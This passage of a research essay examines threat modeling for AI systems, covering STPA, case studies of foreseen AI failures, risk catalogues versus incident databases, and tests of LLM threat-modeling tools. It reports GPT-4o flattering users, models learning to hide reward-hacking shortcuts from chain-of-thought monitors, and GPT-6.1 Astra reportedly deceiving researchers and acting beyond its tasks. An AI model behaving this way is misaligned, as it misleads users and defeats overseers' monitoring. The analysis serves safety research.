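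Rismani and colleagues mention artists' worries that developers train models on their work and that the models threaten their livelihoods. But the six losses in the analysis were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, and the first stage began after the developers had chosen their data sources. Even an analyst who followed every later step perfectly would be unlikely to identify the harm to an illustrator who loses income because a model imitates her style.

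*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help analysts perform STPA. Analysts normally diagram the aircraft or medical device they are studying and leave out their own software. The researchers used the same method but made the tool the subject of the diagram, and they found hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors or someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis.

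A diagram can expose some omissions. If the employee can hold back drafts but no arrow shows them learning of errors that customers found, the gap is visible. An ordinary list of failure modes doesn't show where an item is missing. But the critics are right about any person or thing the diagram leaves out entirely, because a missing arrow is noticeable only between boxes that someone has already drawn.

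A complete diagram of an AI system may be particularly hard to draw. One interviewee in the 2022 study said it was very difficult "to get people to write down a model of the entire system". Other interviewees wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no particular use. The e-mail agent is easier to diagram because the firm knows who its customers are and what the agent is for. The developer of the underlying language model doesn't know that, and would have to draw a separate diagram for each important use.

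The results also depend on skill. Thomas and Van Houdt say an STPA team needs an expert facilitator, typically with years of experience leading large projects, and that success is limited without one. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot in a few weeks. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years. Its engineers were highly educated and experienced, but the project was not producing the expected results.

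If supporters blame every disappointing result on poor execution, no result can count against the method. A company could avoid this by deciding in advance who will do the analysis and how much training they need. Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with those of the company's existing methods, and record the cost and any new scenarios. The comparison would be fairer if another team spent the same number of hours on FMEA or an ordinary workshop, and if the company kept all the lists to check against later incidents.

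## Have AI developers foreseen the failures their systems went on to show?

Checking this requires a list of expected failures, written before a release and kept for comparison with what went wrong. AI companies don't appear to have published such lists, but they have published warnings, rules for their models and accounts of some of their failures. Readers can use these to sort failures into three groups: those the developers did not foresee, those they foresaw but did not test for, and those they foresaw but that happened anyway.

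A company's own account of a failure is usually the best source on what its staff knew. But the company writes it afterwards and has a reputation to protect, so sorting failures into foreseen and unforeseen is more reliable if it also draws on something published before the failure.

### What people did with GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3. The company was particularly worried about influence operations, such as a government spreading misleading political content under false names. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI first designed its rules and detection systems for the risks that research had led it to expect, including misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code.

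OpenAI went on to stop hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI says it had not anticipated some of the misuse, and had anticipated some but not expected it to be so common. It does not say which examples it had anticipated.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the previous model, in February 2019, it listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. Medical spam was therefore a kind of misuse that OpenAI had foreseen but underestimated. Racist role-play is more likely to be a failure it did not foresee, since a user may write such a story for private amusement and never post it. A lenient scorer could still match it to "abusive posts".

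OpenAI also foresaw that people might use GPT-3 for influence operations but misjudged how. In earlier operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI seems to have judged future operations by past ones, much as the flood-plain residents in Robert Kates's research judged future floods by the last big one. A study that scored foresight by category would count "influence operations" as a success, even though the safeguard had little effect.

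### A risk that nobody tested for

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure.

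OpenAI had written about the risk beforehand. In that first account, it linked to a section on avoiding sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. The linked edition is dated April 11, two weeks before the update.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before the release. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some experts who tried the model by hand reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy.

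OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released the update because of their response and later called this "the wrong call". Their approval was weak evidence because people tend to like being flattered, so a more sycophantic model could score better on such a test.

If OpenAI had held a threat-modeling exercise in early April, someone would probably have mentioned sycophancy, and a researcher would have counted that as a correct prediction. But it would have made no difference unless OpenAI had also answered the third of Shostack's questions, "What are we going to do about it?", by writing a test for sycophancy and agreeing to delay the release if the model failed.

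OpenAI seems to have foreseen the risk more clearly than the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, may together have made the model sycophantic. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. STPA is meant to find this kind of interaction. OpenAI also says it had not focused on how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made a sycophantic model more dangerous.

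### A known mistake that companies kept making

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers read this text for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

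*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training was working, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. If the 26 percent increase applies to all shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

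In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any product.

Researchers had warned that grading a model's reasoning during training could teach it to hide its intentions. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to leave the plans out and went on cheating. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally let its automatic graders see the reasoning of some models in training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which OpenAI had released by May 2026, reports no clear harm from these incidents. But OpenAI expected that enough such pressure would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

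Anthropic also accidentally graded the chain of thought in about 8 percent of training episodes for three models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The OpenAI and Anthropic models are recent enough that their developers could have known about the 2025 experiment. Google's run may predate some of the warnings, but it too seems to be a failure that people foresaw but that happened anyway.

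The warnings were about what happens if a developer penalizes a model's reasoning, and these companies did so by accident. A team can know about a danger and still miss the ordinary mistake that leads to it. To prevent the accident, someone had to ask how the reasoning could reach the grader. An FMEA team might have done this if it had come to the step "send the model's answer to the grader" and asked how that step could fail, since one possible failure is that the software sends the reasoning too.

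### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. This case falls outside the three groups because OpenAI tested for the failure and stopped the release.

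OpenAI had decided in advance to look for behavior of this kind. It wrote in its longer account of the sycophancy failure that it already tested models for deception, mainly to track progress. It promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that could stop even the company's own staff from using a model.

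So OpenAI had at least a short list of behaviors to test for, but no public evidence shows that it came from a question-driven exercise. Some of OpenAI's precautions came from experience. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In its account of the path to Astra, OpenAI reports that it used the pause to isolate its training systems better and to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. The stricter thresholds, which followed from that earlier failure, may have helped to stop GPT-6.1.

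Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon connects threats and tests more openly. It puts a section on threat models before the assessment for misuse risks, such as cyberattacks, and for loss of control. That order helps outsiders check whether the tests fit the threats, though it does not prove that Google wrote the threat models first.

The GPT-6.1 case is good evidence that testing can find serious failures before customers do, but weaker evidence that the tests found every such failure, because testers can only report the deception they notice.

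### Comparing lists of AI risks with incidents

Some researchers have compared whole lists of AI risks with databases of incidents. The most detailed comparison is *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which started with 461,181 *model cards*, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The 9,668 cards whose risk sections had real content mentioned 37,401 risks, including repeats.

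Rao and colleagues compared these with 967 risks from the MIT Risk Repository, which collects risks from research and industry frameworks. They then compared both sets with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is based mainly on news reports of harm involving AI.

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
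| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other mentions concerned bias and toxic content (44 percent, compared with 27 percent of incidents) or technical failures and limitations (37 percent, compared with 24 percent). Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 percent of incidents.

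Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. But the percentages measure how often risks are mentioned, and a developer can foresee a risk without mentioning it often. Four percent of 37,401 is still about 1,500 mentions of malicious use. The vagueness of some warnings is better evidence of a blind spot. The card for one text-to-video model warned that the model "outputs realistic faces". Someone could use those faces in a faked video to run a scam, but the warning would not help anyone prevent it.

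About 96 percent of the developers' risk sections were exact copies of others, and the comparison counted the repeats, so a few popular warnings about bias could account for much of the 44 percent. The cards also date from July 2024 or earlier, while the incident database goes back years and runs to January 2025, so many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their warnings.

GPT-4o sorted most of the material into categories. Rao and colleagues compared its choices with the repository's own labels and found that they matched 83 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved malicious use, misinformation or technical failures, and the main conclusion depends on the first two categories. Rao and colleagues say many of the mismatches were not clear errors, because the categories overlap.

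Researchers' greater interest in socioeconomic harm may be justified. As Rao and colleagues point out, such harms develop slowly and are less likely to make the news. The same is probably true of overreliance. If the employees in the e-mail example stop checking the agent's reports, journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

### How broad categories inflate the score

The hospital studies had this problem on a small scale, with entries such as "planner produces undeliverable plan". Categories for AI are often much broader. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports that all 133 incidents its researchers reviewed, from May to November 2025, fitted its categories. But "misuse" accounted for 81 and "unreliable outputs" for another 36, together 88 percent of the total. A team with only those two headings would have learned very little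 about what to prevent.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors in filings with the US securities regulator. An incident counts as covered if the company's filing disclosed that type of risk, even if the filing described nothing like the incident. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the text itself would reduce the number covered. Their sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

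The choice of database also matters. In the data Rao and colleagues used, security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them made up 1 percent of incidents. In *RiskNet* (2026), a newer collection of incidents from the news, the category with the same name made up 9 percent. A risk list that omitted such attacks would therefore look less complete when checked against *RiskNet*. Attacks may have become more common, or the two teams may have collected and sorted the news differently.

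*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a more useful design for this purpose. It matches incidents involving AI agents to one or more entries in an OWASP list of risks for agents, and marks those that fall outside the list, so anyone can see what the list lacks. Some incidents that nobody really foresaw will still match broad entries, but readers can check each match.

### Judging foresight after the fact

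People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers behind the fault-tree experiment, demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events. People who had read how an event ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

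Someone who knows about the GPT-4o failure can easily pick out the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, but a reader in early April 2025 could not have told which of its many rules the next update would break. The testers' remark that the model felt slightly off also seems more important now than it could have at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had similar doubts about the harmless updates, their doubts about this one were a weak warning.

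Whether a failure counts as foreseen also depends on how specific a warning the scorer requires. Almost everyone foresaw that a chatbot might behave badly, and OpenAI foresaw that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, but perhaps nobody foresaw that a signal from users' ratings would combine with other changes to weaken the signal that had restrained sycophancy.

A scorer who knows the outcome will be tempted to choose the statement that fits it. A company can also benefit from this bias by citing a broad warning as proof that it understood the risk. Scorers could reduce the problem by setting the required level of detail before they look at any incidents.

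### Why these cases give no rate of success

If sycophancy, the penalty on reasoning and GPT-6.1's deception all count as foreseen, developers foresaw three failures out of three, leaving aside GPT-3 as a mixed case. Even if these three were a random sample, developers who foresaw only 37 percent of their systems' failures would still get this result about one time in twenty.

The four cases are also far from a random sample, since they all come from three companies that chose to describe them or had to respond to press reports. They leave out failures that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet about, which may well include the ones its staff were least prepared for. Incident databases have a similar problem on a larger scale. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of research based on published incidents.

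The AI Incident Database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but its size doesn't settle what should count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the question of how to distinguish incidents from near misses, and whether an event that could have caused harm but didn't should count at all. GPT-6.1's behavior in the laboratory, for example, harmed no customers. If researchers leave out such cases, the record will omit the problems that testing caught and include only those it missed. Researchers also have to decide whether the accidental training on reasoning at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was one failure or at least three.

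A count of foreseen failures would still leave out the false alarms. To measure precision, researchers would need the company's complete list of predicted failures from before the release, including the false alarms and the failures that its safeguards prevented.

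## Can language models find the threats that people miss?

The KU Leuven students missed most of the threats in a catalogue they had in front of them, probably because there were too many to work through. A language model doesn't get tired and could consider all 166 pairings in the e-mail agent's diagram in a few minutes, so it might catch threats that people overlook for lack of time or patience. There is much less evidence on whether models can find threats that are on no list and that no participant would have thought of.

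Most published tests used models that are at least a generation old. The newest model in any of them is GPT-5, and developers have released stronger ones since, so a low score in these tests doesn't show that the best models of late 2026 would also do poorly.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes a tool with a typical design. The tool collects documents about a system, such as requirements, diagrams and threat models from earlier sessions. It converts each document into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can look up the documents closest to a request, a step called *retrieval*. A language model receives the retrieved text, the diagram and standing instructions, and writes a list of threats. The tool then checks the list and gives it a quality score, and the user can reword the request and try again.

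*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) works through a diagram one data flow at a time. For each flow, it records the source, the destination, and the type and sensitivity of the data. It then retrieves the seven most relevant passages from two catalogues, one of LINDDUN's privacy threats and one of attacks on AI models that the researchers collected from about 30 publications. The language model has to return each threat with a justification, a category and the catalogue it came from.

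A threat can get lost at any of these steps. If no document mentions that customers send crooked scans, the model is unlikely to list the invented sales figures that such scans can cause. Retrieval can miss the relevant catalogue entry, or return so much text that important details get cut off. The final check can also remove a real threat because it looks odd.

### Seventy known flaws

In May 2026, some of ThreMoLIA's developers published a test of the tool, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). They compared ThreMoLIA, using GPT-5, with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram with a fixed library and no language model.

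The researchers ran both tools on two deliberately insecure applications made for security practice. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has 7 known flaws. VulnBank, a mock banking application, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. The tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in a tool's output described it or the condition that would let an attacker exploit it.

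| Application | Tool | Flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two lists merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
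| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |

The fairest comparison on VulnBank is 46 flaws against 35, because ThreMoLIA had no extra documentation in that run. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI support service, while the best ThreMoLIA runs covered all of them. But those 10 are less than half of the 23-flaw gap between Microsoft's tool and the merged list, so the language model also helped find ordinary flaws. In AzureGoat, for example, Microsoft's tool missed a flaw that lets a user open someone else's record by changing a number in a request.

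Together, the two tools covered every flaw in AzureGoat and missed at most five in VulnBank. At least one tool covered every VulnBank flaw related to AI support, and the same was true of access control, login sessions and code that runs in the user's browser.

Adamov and colleagues preferred known flaws to an expert's list of threats because experts disagree, describe threats at different levels of detail and overlook some, whereas a flaw that someone built into an application is certainly there. Matching a general threat to a particular flaw still takes judgment.

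Known flaws are much less useful for measuring precision, because a threat that matches none of them may still be real. ThreMoLIA uses a language model to remove threats it classifies as invented, and the researchers counted the rest as valid. They argue that a system has no maximum number of valid threats. That may be true, but without a maximum, a tool could improve its score by producing hundreds of vague threats.

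GPT-5 may also have learned about these applications in training, since both are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but the model might still recognize the design of a well-known practice application. A new application with unpublished flaws would be a safer test. No people analyzed either application, so the result can't show whether the model found anything a human team would have missed.

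### Comparisons with people's lists

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models that six tools had produced for two systems involving biometric authentication with four sets of results from novices and experts. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools did poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. The instructions a tool gave its model mattered about as much as the model's ability to reason.

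This is the most direct evidence that such tools missed threats that people found, at least with the models of the time. It provides little evidence about whether the tools found threats that people missed, because a score based on resemblance to people's threats gives no credit for a real threat that nobody wrote down.

A tool can also look better than it is because its threats resemble those of experts. Grofsky (2025) compared over 8,000 threats from AegisShield, a tool that uses OpenAI's models, with 243 threats that experts had described in 15 case studies. The generated threats were similar in meaning to the experts' but outnumbered them by more than 30 to 1, so some close matches are unsurprising. AegisShield also produces three threats for each STRIDE category, or 18 in all, whatever the system. This quota can lead the model to pad its list, much as the empty cells in STRIDE's table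 led some students to make up threats.

### What a bank's experts thought of the results

In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners to judge threats that a language model generated for real systems. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, built Auspex by writing the methods of the bank's security staff into the model's instructions. The model first turns a diagram into a detailed description of the system, including its entry points, security boundaries and most important components. It then uses that description to write threat scenarios and assign them to STRIDE categories. Users can correct the text along the way. The process takes minutes, while the researchers say a manual analysis takes weeks or months.

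The test used GPT-4-Turbo and eight of the bank's systems. Auspex generated between 28 and 35 scenarios per system, 246 in total. For each system, an expert who had already produced a threat model of it by hand rated how realistic each scenario was and said whether it was a false positive, meaning that it wasn't a real threat or wasn't possible.

| Expert's view of the scenario | False positive | Not a false positive | Total |
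|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 126 | 142 |
| Neutral | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Unrealistic | 66 | 7 | 73 |
| **Total** | **85** | **161** | **246** |

If the experts were right, precision was 161/246, or 65 percent, which is within the range found in the student experiments with STRIDE. The 16 scenarios that the experts rated as both realistic and false positives may be attacks that happen elsewhere but that the bank's safeguards would stop. One expert rejected far more scenarios than the others. The system that expert reviewed was a platform that runs other applications, but Crossman and colleagues had designed Auspex for single applications.

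Even when a language model saves weeks of analysis, someone still has to check the scenarios it produces. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the average list of about 31 would take nearly eight hours and yield 20 valid threats.

The study didn't measure recall. Crossman and colleagues decided against using the experts' own threat models as reference lists because the bank's experts had no standard way of writing them. They could still have asked each expert which scenarios were missing from the earlier manual analysis. The answers would have come close to showing whether a language model finds threats that people miss.

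### Sorting threats into categories

Other researchers have given models a threat and asked which STRIDE categories it belongs to. This is easier to score, but it doesn't test whether a model can find the threat.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested 52 configurations of eight small Llama models, varying the instructions and how the models generated answers. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. Each model had to classify six threats to 5G mobile networks by making 36 yes-or-no decisions, 14 of which should be "yes".

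The best configuration got 11 of the 14 right and wrongly added 7 others. Its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, was 69 percent. Choosing all six categories for every threat would have scored 56 percent, and by the published figures only 8 of the 52 configurations did better. Models with further training on security or telecommunications texts did not consistently score higher than the general ones. None of the models' outputs contained an expression of uncertainty or a refusal to answer, so a user would have had no warning of which answers to check.

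These results cover only six threats and apply to small models that a company can run on its own hardware. Larger models also made mistakes in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), an earlier study from the same university. The study covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2, Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Carleton University gives the highest accuracy as 72 percent. Developers have since replaced all five models with newer versions.

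In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack finds newer models impressive but calls one published example of their output "frankly, a bad threat model". The example starts with "Assets at risk" and "Likely attackers". Shostack is an experienced judge, but one example can't show how often models produce bad threat models.

### Do models go beyond the catalogues?

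When a tool looks up threats in a catalogue, its results don't show that the model can find threats the catalogue lacks. ThreMoLIA's sources include the OWASP Top 10 for language models, which may explain how it covered VulnBank's AI flaws. PriMod4AI identified attacks on AI models that aren't in LINDDUN, but its second catalogue contained such attacks. These tools may still be useful, since a team with no AI specialist might not know the catalogue entries.

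Some ways of scoring would even count a new threat as a mistake. Grofsky reports that AegisShield linked 85.4 percent of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The remaining 14.6 percent could include errors, threats too vague to match and threats missing from the catalogue, all of which count as failures. Crossman and colleagues describe another tool, ThreatModeling-LLM, whose developers used Microsoft's tool to produce the threats for both training and testing, so a model that missed exactly the threats that Microsoft's tool missed would have scored well.

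To find out, researchers could collect flaws that became public after a model's training had ended and after the last update of the catalogues. They would ask the model to list threats to each system using its design from before the flaw was discovered, once with the catalogues and once without. Teams of people would analyze the same designs. Scorers would judge all the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and count the real flaws on each list that no catalogue entry describes, as well as the false threats.

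The model's training data could still have included an obscure article about a similar flaw. That would matter in a debate about machine creativity, but not to a team that had never seen the article.

### Do several models miss the same threats?

If different models overlook different threats, a team could run several of them and combine the results. Adamov and colleagues' figures allow a rough check for repeated runs with the same model. ThreMoLIA covered 54 of VulnBank's 63 flaws when given some documentation and 52 when given more. The merged list had 58, so both runs missed the same five. The first run missed 9 flaws and the second missed 11. If those misses had been unrelated, the two runs would probably have had only one or two in common (9 × 11 / 63 is about 1.6).

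Capture-recapture, which estimated the missing risks in the warfarin workshops, would have been badly misleading here. It estimates a total of 55 × 53 / 49 − 1, or about 58.5 flaws, so the merged list of 58 would have looked complete. Some flaws are probably just hard to spot in a diagram, and five is a small number. Even so, agreement between two runs of one model is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

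Savaliya and colleagues compared two models, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The models agreed 78 percent of the time on whether a threat was present for a face recognition system, and 72 percent of the time for a self-driving car. The paper also gives kappa values of 0.75 and 0.69. These look too high, because for a single set of yes-or-no decisions with 78 percent agreement, the paper's formula can't produce a kappa above about 0.58.

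Even the percentages probably overstate how similar the models are, because both models drew on the same catalogues and the researchers treated two threats as one if their names shared enough words. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would count as the same threat, although the first reconstructs private data and the second copies the model. More importantly, the comparison leaves out any threat that neither model named.

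Models seem to have different strengths. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a test on cloud systems, found GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro best at identifying threats, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the most sophisticated threat models but had trouble categorizing threats. In the 5G study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision, and Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher recall. But Pourhanifeh and colleagues also report that the models in that study had difficulty recognizing a threat's secondary categories, so they may share this weakness.

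Another approach is to have several copies of a model, or several different models, play the participants in a card game. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) tested this with LINDDUN GO and found that a simulated group could be more accurate and thorough than a single model. Copies of the same model might still overlook the same threats, even after a long discussion.

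Omissions could also build up over time. ThreMoLIA can retrieve earlier threat models, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues cite research in which language models favored text generated by other models. If a company keeps feeding generated lists back into its tool, later lists may omit the same threats as the first.

A better test would run models from at least five developers on the same unpublished applications and record which flaws each one missed. Researchers could then compare the number of flaws that all the models missed with the number expected if their misses were unrelated. Adding a few human teams would show whether a person or another model is more likely to find the remaining flaws. For the e-mail agent, an office worker who has seen the crooked scans might well contribute more than another model.

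### Do people stop thinking once they have a list?

A generated list is a very long cue, so it could widen or narrow what people think of. In *Privy* (2025), people used a language model to consider the privacy risks of AI products. One participant read the suggested uses of a feature for choosing who sees a post, then thought of another problem: a user might exclude one group without considering that other people could pass the post on. Others worried that the suggestions would bias their thinking and make them less engaged.

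People may also give up a correct suspicion when a language model disagrees with them. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants worked with a model to detect phishing and network intrusions. One participant suspected an intrusion that the model had classified as normal. The researchers warn that people who lack confidence in their own knowledge may defer to the model. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma expected that people who trusted a model's first advice might accept more false threats.

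Some of the experts who evaluated Auspex may have deferred to the model. Crossman and colleagues asked the eight experts to correct the STRIDE categories that the model had assigned. Seven of them changed nothing across more than 200 scenarios. The researchers take this as a sign that the categories were good. But the same experts judged about a third of the scenarios to be false, and models have made many errors in tests of STRIDE classification. Some experts may therefore not have checked the categories closely.

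People who had used Farsight listed more harms on their own immediately afterwards, which is some evidence in the other direction. None of these studies tested whether having a generated list changes how many threats people find that aren't on it.

*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of how language models affect penetration testing, has a good design to adapt. It paired 40 testers by experience and randomly split each pair between two conditions. Two experts independently scored every finding, and a third helped settle disagreements.

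For threat modeling, researchers could plant 20 flaws in a new application, generate a list of threats and delete every entry that pointed to five of the flaws. One group would work without the list, one would receive it at the start, and one would receive it after writing down its own ideas. All three would have the same amount of time, and the researchers would count only how many of the five omitted flaws each group found. If the group that started with the list found fewer than the group without it, the list would have narrowed people's thinking. The third group would show whether a team can avoid this by waiting an hour before opening the list.

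## How should an exercise for an advanced AI deployment be run and checked?

No experiment has shown which kind of exercise works best for an AI system, but companies can't wait for one. The largest developers already have to identify risks before they release a model, and thousands of smaller firms are connecting agents to their customers' data. Both groups can build a reasonable procedure, mostly from evidence in other fields.

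### What the largest developers have to do

The EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly the risks of large-scale harm from these models' capabilities. Companies can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

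Under the chapter, a company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own model and similar ones, and then decide which of the risks are systemic. Four risks are on every company's list from the start: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company then writes scenarios of how each risk could come about.

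According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, companies must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and leave a safety margin. The margin has to account for possible weaknesses in their assessments, for example by considering how accurate similar assessments have been. A company can know this accuracy only if it has kept its old predictions and checked them.

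The code requires a "structured process" but lets the company choose the method, which could be STPA, a deck of cards or a two-hour meeting. The developers' own documents aren't much more specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) mentions various structured processes for identifying risks but doesn't describe them, and it arrives at the same four categories as the code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) draws on the company's own risk lists, its experts and outside research. It has specific scenarios for four similar areas and commits the company to keep looking for others, but doesn't explain how. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, and its first Risk Report under the new policy concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

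*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 32 percent. For finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed, all 12 developers scored between 0 and 10 percent. These scores measure public commitments, so a company with good internal practices could score badly. They also predate the 2026 documents, although Google DeepMind's one-sentence commitment to keep looking would probably not have scored much higher.

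The close agreement among the developers' lists is weak evidence that they are complete, because the companies read one another's frameworks and answer to the same regulators. The lists also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's definition, for example, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A firm that builds a product on one of these models still has to find its own failure modes, and the code's safety chapter doesn't apply to that firm.

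### From one agent to a team

Suppose the market research firm from the first section replaces its e-mail agent with a team of twelve. Some agents read customers' PDFs and extract the sales figures, and others write the reports. A program checks that the monthly figures in each report add up to the annual total, and labels the report "accepted" or "rejected". An employee reads one in ten of the accepted reports before the firm sends them all out. Every agent can open a shared folder of earlier reports and their labels to see how another agent handled a similar customer. The agents' instructions forbid them to make up missing figures.

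The firm plans to launch in two months and wants to know what could go wrong.

### Write first, look at the cards later

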